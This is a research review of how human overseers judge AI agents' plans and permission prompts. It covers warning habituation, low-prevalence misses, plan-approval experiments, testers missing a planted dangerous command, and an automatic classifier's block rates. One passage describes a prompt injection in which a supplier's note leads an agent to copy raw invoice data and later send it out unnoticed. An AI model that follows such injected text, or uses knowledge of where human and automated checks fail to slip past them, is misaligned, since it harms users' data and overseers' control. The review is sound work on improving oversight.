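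The effect also occurs in skilled work with serious consequences. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%.

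One cause is that people give up the search sooner when they rarely find anything. Another is that they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, which can be sensible. Suppose an overseer forms an impression of how suspicious each plan looks. Sound plans score 0 on average and bad plans score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The overseer rejects every plan above some threshold *t*. If *b* is the share of bad plans and both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the best threshold is

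*t* = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − *b*) / *b*].

| Share of bad plans | Best threshold | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.9 | 17% | 0.2% |

The overseers in the top and bottom rows are equally good at telling good plans from bad. The catch rate drops from 84% to 17% only because nearly every plan in the bottom row is sound, so a strict overseer would mostly be rejecting good work. If letting a bad plan through does 49 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the best threshold when 2% of plans are bad goes back to 1.0, and the overseer should accept wrongly rejecting 16% of good plans. Few people will tolerate that rate from their own tools, especially if someone else suffers most of the harm from a bad plan.

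People may therefore catch a much smaller share of bad plans in ordinary use, where perhaps one plan in fifty is bad, than in an experiment where half of them are.

The comparison with visual search has limits. A searcher knows what the target looks like, while the flaw in a plan may be a missing step. People in these experiments also judge hundreds of pictures in quick succession, and some of their misses are slips of the hand. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that most of the effect disappeared when people could take back their last answer, although many misses remained in later experiments with harder images. Such slips seem more likely when someone is approving a stream of commands than when a plan arrives twice a day. But the effect was also large for the radiologists, who weren't racing through pictures in a laboratory.

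### Permission lists and consent forms

In 2012, Android phones listed an app's permissions before installing it, and the owner could either accept the whole list or cancel. Among older prompts, this one most resembles plan approval, because the owner gave one answer to several items before anything ran. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory.

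In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 42% of those in the laboratory didn't know the list of permissions existed. The online survey asked what three randomly chosen permissions allowed an app to do, and 3% of respondents answered all three correctly. A majority said they had refused an app because of its permissions, and 20% of the laboratory participants could describe a case in detail.

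These figures measure attention and understanding. Felt and her colleagues didn't plant a malicious app, so the study cannot show how many people would have stopped one. They also thought that the minority who paid attention might protect everyone else by writing warnings in user reviews. Usually only one person reads an agent's plan for a private task, so that person can't rely on warnings from others.

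Overseers will probably give a plan more attention than phone users gave an Android permission list, because a plan describes what the agent intends to do about their own problem. The Android list used the operating system's stock phrases to describe what an app *could* do, and many of those phrases were the same for harmless and harmful apps. Approving a plan can also change what the agent may do without asking, as in Claude Code. That permission is much more like the Android list, and I expect people to give it about as little attention.

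Long plans are less likely to be read. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites a study of the browsing records of more than 90,000 American households, in which only one or two software shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement. The share of people who say they read such terms and privacy policies ranges from 1% to 65% across surveys. Plans will probably be read more often than licence agreements, which are long, nearly identical and irrelevant to what the shopper wants. But such a wide range in the surveys is a good reason to distrust overseers' own estimates of how often they read plans.

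People also carry habits from one dialog to another. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording, and buttons that showed the decision was voluntary, made people less likely to consent. The more a dialog looked like a licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell inferred that years of compulsory licence screens had trained people to accept without thinking. If so, the appearance of an approval window matters even the first time someone sees it, because a plan with a bright "Accept" button underneath resembles the screens people have learned to accept.

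The choices people are offered also affect whether they consent. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports three experiments with cookie notices, involving more than 80,000 visitors to a German website in total. More visitors accepted tracking when they had a simple yes or no than when they had to allow particular uses of cookies. The same visitors might approve a plan more readily as a whole than step by step. That wouldn't by itself make them worse overseers. Accepting cookies expresses a preference, and the experiments included no bad request for visitors to catch.

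### Warnings that people obeyed

By 2013, many security researchers believed that users ignored every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) checked this against 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown during normal browsing. Users could leave the page or click through the warning and continue.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
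| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be an imitation that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity (SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Warnings about harmful software and imitation sites were nearly always correct, so the first two rows are close to catch rates. People heeded 77% to 93% of these warnings. This is the best evidence in the older literature that an ordinary, untrained person who is thinking about something else will heed a prompt, and it comes from real behaviour on a scale no laboratory can match.

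The SSL warnings are harder to interpret, because many came from badly configured but harmless sites. Chrome's 70.2% click-through rate could mean that users were careless or that they knew which sites were harmless. The gap between the browsers is also hard to interpret, because Firefox remembered a user's exception for a site by default, while Chrome asked again every time. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times has a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Agents' approval logs must contain the same distortion, since a developer who tells an agent to stop asking about harmless commands removes many easy approvals from the record.

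Earlier laboratory studies had found much higher click-through rates. In two that used warnings similar to Firefox's SSL warning, between 55% and 80% of participants clicked through. In one of these, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another study, of a bank login, 53% of all participants clicked through, compared with only 36% of those who used their own passwords. Experiments on agents' plans usually involve an invented company and invented data, so they may also make overseers look more careless than they are.

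The field data still show signs of fatigue. In Chrome, people clicked through the most common SSL error more often and faster than the rarer ones. About half of those who clicked through any SSL warning did so within roughly 1.5 seconds. Some more technically skilled groups also did worse. In Firefox, Linux users clicked through 18.2% of warnings about harmful software, compared with 7.1% for Windows users. In Chrome, Windows users clicked through more often than Linux users, so I wouldn't rely much on this difference, but people who use coding agents do tend to resemble the Linux users.

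Requiring an extra click did little to stop people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome required two clicks to bypass its warnings about harmful software and Firefox only one, yet people bypassed Chrome's more often. People also rarely opened explanations behind a link, pressing "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings. If an approval prompt puts the full command or the list of affected files behind a link, the overseer will probably decide without reading them.

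The obedience to browser warnings that Akhawe and Felt measured depended on the warnings being rare and usually right. A browser warning appears only after an automatic check has found something suspicious, and the people who saw Chrome's warning about harmful software saw it about three times each, on average, in roughly five weeks. Most prompts to approve an agent's plan are neither rare nor usually right, because one appears for every plan and nearly all plans are sound. A product in which an automatic reviewer lets routine actions through and asks the user only about suspicious ones is much closer to a browser warning, provided that the reviewer is accurate.

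The design of a warning can also push people towards the safe answer. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to make leaving the page the visually obvious choice, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. This works because the designer knows which answer is safe, which isn't the case with an ordinary plan. Highlighting "Reject" there would only raise the false rejection rate.

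### The same window every day

Attention to a warning fades quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. It dropped less when the warning looked different each time.

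Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured both brain responses and decisions, because a weaker brain response does not necessarily mean a worse decision. They first scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements on five consecutive days. Participants looked at fewer points on each warning as the week went on, though their attention partly recovered overnight. They then ran a field experiment in which 102 students installed apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks.

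The students chose three apps a day from an online store that seemed to have no connection with the researchers. Before each installation, the store listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers had forbidden four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging the student's credit card, and each student had passed a quiz on them. At the start, students rejected 87% of the apps whose lists included a forbidden permission. By the end of three weeks, students who saw the same list design every time rejected 55%, and those who saw a changing design rejected 76%.

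This comes closer than any other habituation study to measuring a catch rate over time, which is the measure needed to judge an approval step. The decline in correct refusals can't be due to bad requests being rare, because more than a third of the requests were bad. Ignorance is also an unlikely explanation, since students still rated the forbidden permissions as very worrying when the experiment ended. They weren't overloaded with requests either, as they saw fewer than five a day. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each further request in the unchanging design lowered the odds of a correct refusal by about 2.7%. That drop is hardly noticeable from one day to the next, but over 70 requests it compounds to about 85%.

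Even in the unchanging design, every app asked for different permissions, and only the look of the window stayed the same. I find this the most worrying detail for plan approval, because it suggests that people can become habituated to plans even though no two are alike. Variety may offer somewhat better protection for plans, which can contain anything, whereas the store drew its requests from only 17 short phrases.

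Some of the decline may also have been reasonable learning. The apps were safe, so a student who let a forbidden one through saw nothing bad happen and might have concluded that the rule was overcautious. An overseer who approves a plan without reading it usually sees nothing bad happen either. In later experiments with coding agents, people caught fewer problems as a single session went on, a much faster decline than one over three weeks.

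### Whose request is it?

In nearly all of these studies, the right answer didn't depend on what the participant wanted, because the gauges were always correct or the researchers had listed the forbidden permissions. An overseer who reads a plan, however, compares it with what they asked for and why. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Let the Agent Do It?* about developers who approve an agent's commands. An Android permission concerned access to a protected resource, such as the camera. When an agent chooses a command during a task, the developer has to judge both what the command will do and whether it belongs to the work they delegated.

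Having written the request helps the overseer a great deal with the second question. The employee booking a shuttle already knows the right pick-up spot, whereas participants in the simulator studies had no such advantage. It helps much less when the overseer doesn't understand a command's consequences, or when a harmful step fits the request. Experimenters who give participants a ready-made request remove this advantage, so they may measure lower catch rates than the same people would achieve on their own tasks.

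## Experiments in which people review an agent's plan

Only a handful of experiments have asked people to judge an agent's plan before it runs. In the largest, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, three of which had imperfect plans. Involving people in the planning or the execution generally neither helped them see when to trust the agent nor improved the results. Participants trusted the imperfect plans about as often as the sound ones, and those who could edit the plans made them slightly worse on average. However, the flaws in the plans were unusual, which strongly affects what we can conclude from the experiment.

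### Six tasks and four groups

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. It wrote a numbered plan with up to three levels of detail, then turned it into calls to software tools. The tools were simulated, so no real payments or flights resulted.

In a small pilot, people rated how risky it would be to leave various tasks to such an agent. The researchers then chose three tasks from the riskier half (exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a TV repair) and three from the safer half (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan). The plans were imperfect for all three riskier tasks and sound for all three safer ones.

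Everyone saw the agent's plan for every task, but the four groups differed in what they could do about it.

| | Agent acts alone | Participant checks each action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant cannot change the plan | 63 people | 64 people |
| Participant can edit the plan | 61 people | 60 people |

People who edited the plan could retype any step or use buttons to add, delete or split steps. People who checked the execution saw each action before it ran and could let it proceed, send the agent feedback, or specify a different action. Few experiments test both plan editing and action approval on the same tasks, as this one does.

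Participants earned about £8 an hour, plus 5 pence for each high-quality plan and 5 pence for each correct result, so careful work on all six tasks earned them at most 60 pence extra.

### One of the imperfect plans

A tutorial taught participants that the agent turns each top-level step of a plan into exactly one action. This rule helps reveal a flaw in the plan for the currency task, condensed here. The user has supplied an account number and password and wants to make two transactions, buying 10,000 euros with dollars and selling 5,000 dollars for euros.

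1. Log in to the account.
   - 1.1 Get the account number and password.
   - 1.2 Log in.
   - 1.3 Check that the login worked.
2. Exchange the currency.
   - 2.1 Buy euros: get the amount (10,000), make the purchase, confirm it.
   - 2.2 Sell dollars: get the amount (5,000), check the dollar balance, make the sale, confirm it.

Step 2 contains two transactions, but the agent performs only one action for it, so it buys the euros and never sells the dollars. To fix this, a participant had to split step 2 into two top-level steps, even though the original plan described what the user wanted well enough for a bank clerk to follow easily.

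The other two flaws are just as technical. The credit card plan has no step for finding the full card number, though the user gave only the last five digits. The TV repair plan ends by sending the customer the reservation number, as the customer had asked, but the agent had no tool for sending it. In the example run that He and colleagues print, the agent requested the repair a second time instead. Participants were supposed to delete the step. They could have worked this out, but only by opening the list of available tools and comparing it with the plan line by line.

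### Could people tell the plans apart?

For each plan, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted that carrying it out could produce a correct outcome. The researchers separately graded every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it covered the whole request with all the necessary details. They combined the two into a score for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the quality of the plan:

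calibrated trust = 1 if the answer is yes and the grade is 5, or the answer is no and the grade is below 5; otherwise 0.

Answering "no" to an imperfect plan is therefore roughly equivalent to catching it, and answering "no" to a sound plan is roughly equivalent to wrongly rejecting it. The equivalence is only rough because nobody in the experiment could refuse a plan.

The two groups that could not edit the plans judged the same six. Depending on the task and the group, 81% to 97% of people judged the sound plans correctly, and 3% to 21% judged the imperfect ones correctly. Averaged across tasks and groups, the reported rate of distrust was 13% for both kinds of plan, so these people did no better than an overseer who rejects 13% of plans at random. Someone who approved every plan would score 100% on the sound plans and zero on the imperfect ones, so the high scores on sound plans don't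 show that people can recognise a good plan.

He et al. report a strong correlation (0.72) between plan quality and calibrated trust, and infer that people calibrate their trust better when the plan is good. Because nearly everyone said yes, most of that correlation follows from how calibrated trust was scored. The correlation between plan quality and trust itself was 0.06.

The score itself has a weakness, because participants answered a question about the outcome but the researchers marked their answers against the plan's grade, and the outcome and the grade often didn't match. The table covers the group that could neither edit the plan nor check the actions.

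| Task | Plan's grade | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

The study counted trusting the credit card plan as a mistake, although the agent got the task right in 78% of runs. That success rate is odd, because according to the paper's appendix, the missing card number prevents correct execution. The study also counted distrusting the Japan plan as a mistake, although the agent nearly always failed at that task.

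It may be fairer to ignore the grades and compare the least and most successful plans. In this group, an average of 15% distrusted the currency and Japan plans, which almost never worked, and about 10% distrusted the alarm and flight plans, which almost always did. That is only slightly better than guessing. Trust stayed between 79% and 94% across plans whose success rates ranged from zero to 98%.

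People who knew language models or automatic assistants well trusted the agent more in general, but they were no better at judging its plans.

### Editing repaired one plan and damaged others

Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They pressed the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times. Yet the average grade of the plans fell from 3.8 to 3.6 in one editing group and to 3.7 in the other.

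The currency plan was the main success. Its average grade rose from 2.0 to 2.3 and 2.4 in the two groups of editors, and the agent completed both transactions for 10% of one group and 13% of the other. The agent never completed both with the original plan, so these completions are the experiment's clearest measure of how often editors caught a flaw, which was roughly one in nine. A few more editors may have found the flaw and then run into a different error.

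Editing made all three sound plans worse, especially the alarm plan. The agent set the alarms correctly for 75% and 82% of the editors, compared with 95% and 89% of the people who could not edit. He and colleagues don't report how many sound plans the editors spoiled, but their totals imply that it was at least 27. The editors started with 363 sound plans. Across the experiment, 717 plans had the top grade, and 381 of these came from people who could not edit, which leaves 336 for the editors. The number spoiled is higher than 27 if any of the repaired plans earned the top grade. The researchers had also excluded four participants for producing more than three low-quality plans each, so the real damage was probably a little greater.

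One likely reason is that the editors thought editing was their job. They had just completed a tutorial on how to change plans, and the bonus rewarded good plans. An employee whose manager expects comments on every plan might edit for the same reason. This is another reason not to treat a high rate of editing as evidence that people catch a high share of errors.

The researchers had predicted that editing would make people more critical by putting them in a debugging mindset. But participants who edited had calibrated trust scores no higher than anyone else's, and their scores were significantly lower on the alarm task.

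### When checking each action helped

Of the 124 people who checked the execution, 114 intervened at least once. Their checks made a statistically significant difference to the results on one task, the trip to Japan.

Under the Japan plan, the agent was supposed to show the user several itineraries and ask which one to book. When it ran without user involvement, it chose an itinerary itself, usually one that did not fit the request. Reading the plan carefully would not have revealed this, because the plan left the choice to the user. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, but treating the Japan plan that way would have misled them.

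People who checked each action could see the wrong choice before the agent made it. In those groups, 22% and 23% ended with a correct result, compared with 3% and 6% in the groups where the agent acted alone. Approving actions worked better than approving the plan, but more than three-quarters of the people who approved each action still ended up with the wrong trip.

On the currency task, checking did not help people who couldn't edit the plan. None of these 64 people completed both transactions. Some may well have noticed that the agent never sold the dollars, but the software didn't let them add a step once execution had begun.

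Across all six tasks, people who could both edit plans and check actions got correct results 56% of the time, compared with 54% for people who could do neither. Editing plans raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking actions affected how much effort people felt they had made. Participants also felt less confident about whichever stage they had worked on. This lower confidence, which could be healthy in an overseer, did not come with better judgement.

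### Plausible plans or obscure flaws?

He and colleagues suspect that the plans misled people by looking tidy and logical. Some participants' comments support this. One found the planning stage hard and mostly kept the default plans because they looked fine.

The flaws suggest more simply that participants didn't know enough to find them. They had to predict how a particular piece of software would turn text into actions, and they had learned about it only a few minutes earlier. None of the six plans had an error like a wrong amount or a wrong account, which people would at least notice in a plan for their own money. If polish is the problem, people need a reason to slow down, but slowing down won't help much if they lack knowledge. In that case, it would be better to show beside each step the action the agent expects to take, as the researchers propose.

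Low stakes may have mattered too, since the money was imaginary and the requests were someone else's. Participants who could neither edit nor check had no financial reason to judge the plans well, because their bonus depended on the plan and the result, and they could affect neither. People trusted a plan less when they saw more risk in the task (correlation −0.29), so real stakes might have made them warier. But the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality, because every risky task had an imperfect plan and every safe task had a sound one.

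The experiment was easier than ordinary use in one respect. Half of the plans were imperfect, so the low-prevalence effect (people's tendency to miss rare problems more often than common ones) had little chance to add to the misses.

### Plans that a reader can check

People review plans better when they can see all the information they need. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, gave 30 people a puzzle in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. Each plan was a list of moves. A careful reader could track the robot's location and notice an impossible move, such as leaving room 1 when the robot is in room 3.

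Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners. One planner was a classical solver, a search program whose plans were always correct. The other three used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one of the two plans from each was wrong. Participants accepted or rejected every plan and earned a bonus for judging correctly.

| Planner | What participants knew when they decided | Plans judged correctly |
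| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical solver | Only the plan | 88% |
| GPT-4o | Only the plan | 76% |
| GPT-4o with an explanation | Whether the plan was right, and why | 88% |
| GPT-4o with a revision | The plan after the model had rewritten part of it | 69% |

Only the first two rows measure unaided judgement of the agent's original plan. All the solver's plans were correct, so the first row implies a false rejection rate of 12%. If people accepted GPT-4o's correct plans at the same rate, they must have rejected about 64% of its wrong ones to reach 76% overall. That estimate is rough, because people trusted GPT-4o less than the solver and may have rejected more of its correct plans too. Even so, the gap between the rejection rates for wrong and correct plans is far wider than in the experiment with everyday tasks.

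Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations make people more accurate. But the explanation told participants whether the plan was right before they decided, so the improvement is less surprising than the 12% of these decisions they still got wrong. The result is little evidence about explanations from an agent that misses a flaw in its plan or hides it from the overseer.

Participants also rated their trust in each planner from 1 to 7. Before learning whether the plan in front of them was correct, they gave the solver 5.7 on average and GPT-4o 4.0. Reading the plans probably explains only part of that difference, because by the second plan participants already knew how the first had turned out. Average trust in GPT-4o was 4.5 after participants had the chance to have a plan revised and 3.9 without that chance, although they judged the revised plans slightly less accurately. Neither the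 difference in trust nor the difference in accuracy was statistically significant. The researchers' worry that revision leads people to trust the planner too much is therefore still a hypothesis, though a reasonable one, since most approval screens offer to revise the plan.

Most real plans probably fall between the currency task and the puzzle. The shuttle plan is closer to the puzzle, and a plan to reorganise a database is closer to the currency task.

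### Experiments from 2026

Newer studies have used better models, but they have mostly measured how people work with plans. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether people find errors. Its thirteen participants worked at an American industrial research laboratory, and all used language models at least daily. They received plans that could contain errors and had to correctly answer questions such as how many chapters the *Harry Potter* books have on average. GPT-4o revised the plans on request. Participants could also run any step and look at its output, which gave them much more information than the plan alone.

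They got the right answer in 71% of tasks with a basic editor and 64% with a more advanced one. Their finished plans were nearly complete, averaging 2.9 and 2.8 out of 3 on a checklist of essential steps, so a plan can evidently contain all the right steps and still lead to a wrong answer.

Ten of the 13 participants inspected the plan before running anything, and the other three ran it early to see what went wrong. Early in the session, participants often recalculated results by hand or traced them back through the steps. In the second half, they increasingly accepted results that looked plausible. Sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, so this decline in checking happened in less than three hours. The researchers observed the decline but did not count checks, and they attribute it to fatigue and to people hurrying to finish.

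Flawed plans are quickly becoming rare. In the same paper, He, Kim and colleagues had three OpenAI models write plans for the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the currency plan, produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software could not read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced five. Most of the faults were broken links between steps or mismatched inputs and outputs, while the overall logic was sound. The formatting flaw in the currency plan is therefore less unusual than it looks, at least for weaker models. At GPT-5-mini's rate, an overseer would see one faulty plan in 40, and models have improved since. A study that relied on natural errors would need hundreds of plans to measure how often people catch them, so researchers now have to plant errors.

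In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), Kumar, Dutta and other Microsoft researchers built a plan mode for an agent that edits Excel workbooks, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared it with the same agent without planning. Each of the 24 participants did one task with each version, such as creating a household budget or choosing a film from a large table. The planning agent asked questions first and then showed a plan of at most seven steps, which people could rewrite, reorder or run in part.

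Only ten of the 24 participants changed the first plan at all, and two of them edited it directly. But 14 liked being able to edit or rearrange the steps, because it made them feel they could steer the agent. The finished workbooks were much the same with and without planning. Kumar and colleagues see value in controls that people like to have even when they don't use them. Such controls may make a tool more pleasant, but the result is worrying if they are meant as a safeguard, because people can feel in control without having changed or prevented anything.

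The 14 people who left the plan alone were not necessarily careless, because the agent's questions may have cleared up many misunderstandings before it presented a plan. It asked 99 questions across the sessions, and participants answered 88 of them. Participants stated 37% of their new requirements in answer to a question and only 7% after seeing the plan. Asking good questions seems to be a better way to find out what someone wants than showing them a plan and waiting for objections. But questions don't help against an agent that understands the request and intends to do something else.

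*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* can't show how many flaws people missed, because nobody knew which plans were flawed. In contrast, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) put deliberate errors, such as missing, misordered and unnecessary steps, in plans for writing tasks. It tested questions meant to make people examine a plan.

None of these experiments planted a dangerous or deceptive plan. At worst, participants could approve a plan that failed at its task. People could catch dangerous plans more often, because a step that empties a savings account is alarming even to someone who knows nothing about the software. Deceptive plans could be harder to catch, because the currency plan misled most of its readers even though nobody had tried to deceive them.

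## Experiments on dangerous, silently wrong and deceptive agents

In most experiments on dangerous requests, people approved or refused single actions rather than whole plans. In the largest of these experiments, 910 of 1,053 paid testers approved a command they should have refused.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic described the experiment in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired the testers for a coding study, where they used the agent in an environment built for the study and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was recording.

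Testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier, the automatic reviewer that replaces most approval prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In Anthropic's command-by-command comparison, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. The number that both stopped and the number that neither stopped follow by subtraction.

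| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If these testers had also checked the commands that the classifier allowed, the number stopped would have risen from 937 to 943, increasing the share stopped by less than one percentage point. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed were probably harder for people to spot too. The experiment didn't test people who see only the few requests that a classifier passes on to them.

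Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would explain the decline, but it can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even near the start. Part of the decline may also have occurred because the people who had already answered 50 prompts were the ones who clicked quickly. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. Each session contained only one, so the low-prevalence effect probably lowered the catch rate throughout.

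The testers had nothing of their own at stake. A tester might have approved a command because it could do little harm in a test environment, but refused it on a work computer. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. It's hard to say which effect was larger, but I doubt that realistic stakes alone would turn 13.6% into an acceptable rate for a safeguard.

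Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result to support a change to it. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, provides some support for the classifier's score. It wrote synthetic attacks and inserted them into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of the full set at first, and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it against some of those attacks.

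More seriously, Anthropic reports no false rejection rate for either the testers or the classifier. The classifier clearly doesn't block everything, since only about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, contain any block. But that figure doesn't show how many of those blocks were mistakes, or how much sound work the testers would have stopped. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its experiment gives little reason to expect them to do this well unless the higher stakes make them read more carefully.

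The result shouldn't be generalized to plans either. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission prompts, so they evidently treat the two differently.

### An experiment that counted both kinds of mistake

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, did measure false rejections. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from an agent, and compared several designs of the approval window. The 20 people with a conventional window, which gave a short description of the next action, correctly denied 54 of 120 unsafe requests (45%) and wrongly denied 10 of 120 sound ones (about 8%).

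The volunteers clearly had some ability to tell unsafe requests from sound ones, whereas Anthropic's figures can't show whether its testers did. The volunteers also caught 45% of the bad requests, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. But they worked in much easier conditions, since half of the requests were unsafe, judging them was their only job, and they stopped after 12. I would treat 45% as closer to what people can do when they concentrate on a prompt, and 13.6% as closer to what they do when prompts interrupt other work.

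Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent has permission to send files, and the file's name is unremarkable. Catching the problem requires knowing what went into the file, which a conventional approval window doesn't show.

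### Finished work that looks right

Overseers have much more information when they review finished work, because they can open it and try it out. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of review with 36 programmers, who each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it was wrong and failed an automatic check, with a comment that pointed out the problem. On the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the check. The researchers had told all participants that the check covered only basic functions.

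People readily identified the faults that the check exposed, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Two-thirds of the tasks contained a fault of some kind, so rarity can't explain the misses.

One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the total should then have been zero. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked how far people got with each silent defect.

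| What the programmer did | Silent defects (of 71) |
| --- | --- |
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects by other routes. Almost everyone did some checking, so they didn't need a reminder to check. They most often missed defects because they chose the wrong checks. Many reran an example or asked the agent to review its own code, which felt like verification but couldn't expose the defect. In five cases people had the evidence on the screen and misread it.

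They also had little idea that they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Of the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed, and one said the opposite.

The researchers hoped that sensors might reveal lapses that people don't notice in themselves. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. None of the watch's measures reliably separated fixed defects from missed ones. Across the whole group, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed a defect, but among those who fixed one defect and missed another, their eyes settled on more points when they fixed it. These results therefore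 give little support for a product that detects lapses from a wandering gaze. Time was a better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed a defect and 5.8 when they missed one, although some of that difference must be the time it takes to make the repair.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

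Seeing the agent fail may have made people more attentive, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, an employer who plants errors to keep overseers alert would have to plant them very often. The effect of feedback on people's own mistakes could last longer. After three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had worked, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice could also explain some of that improvement.

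These programmers missed about three in five silent defects, even with working code in front of them and several minutes to check it. A person approving a written plan can't run it to see what happens, so I expect people to miss equally subtle faults in plans at least as often.

### Overseeing an agent on manipulative web pages

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result for human oversight. Dark patterns are page designs that steer visitors into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the visitor's data. The researchers built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, on the other eight, without knowing what the study was about. They watched recordings of the agent and could pause the video, let it continue to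 signal approval, or skip the rest to object.

Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they oversaw the agent. In Tang and colleagues' figures, oversight raised the rate in ten designs, lowered it in two, and made no difference in four, where everyone avoided the manipulation both ways. They write, however, that oversight helped in 14 of the 16.

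Some of this improvement is due to the agent. When tested by itself, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 designs, so the overseer had little to catch on those pages. On the other five, Operator stopped to ask the user, and those pages are better evidence of the overseer's contribution.

| Dark pattern | People who avoided it alone | People who avoided it while overseeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
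| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| False impression that an account is required | 40% | 25% |
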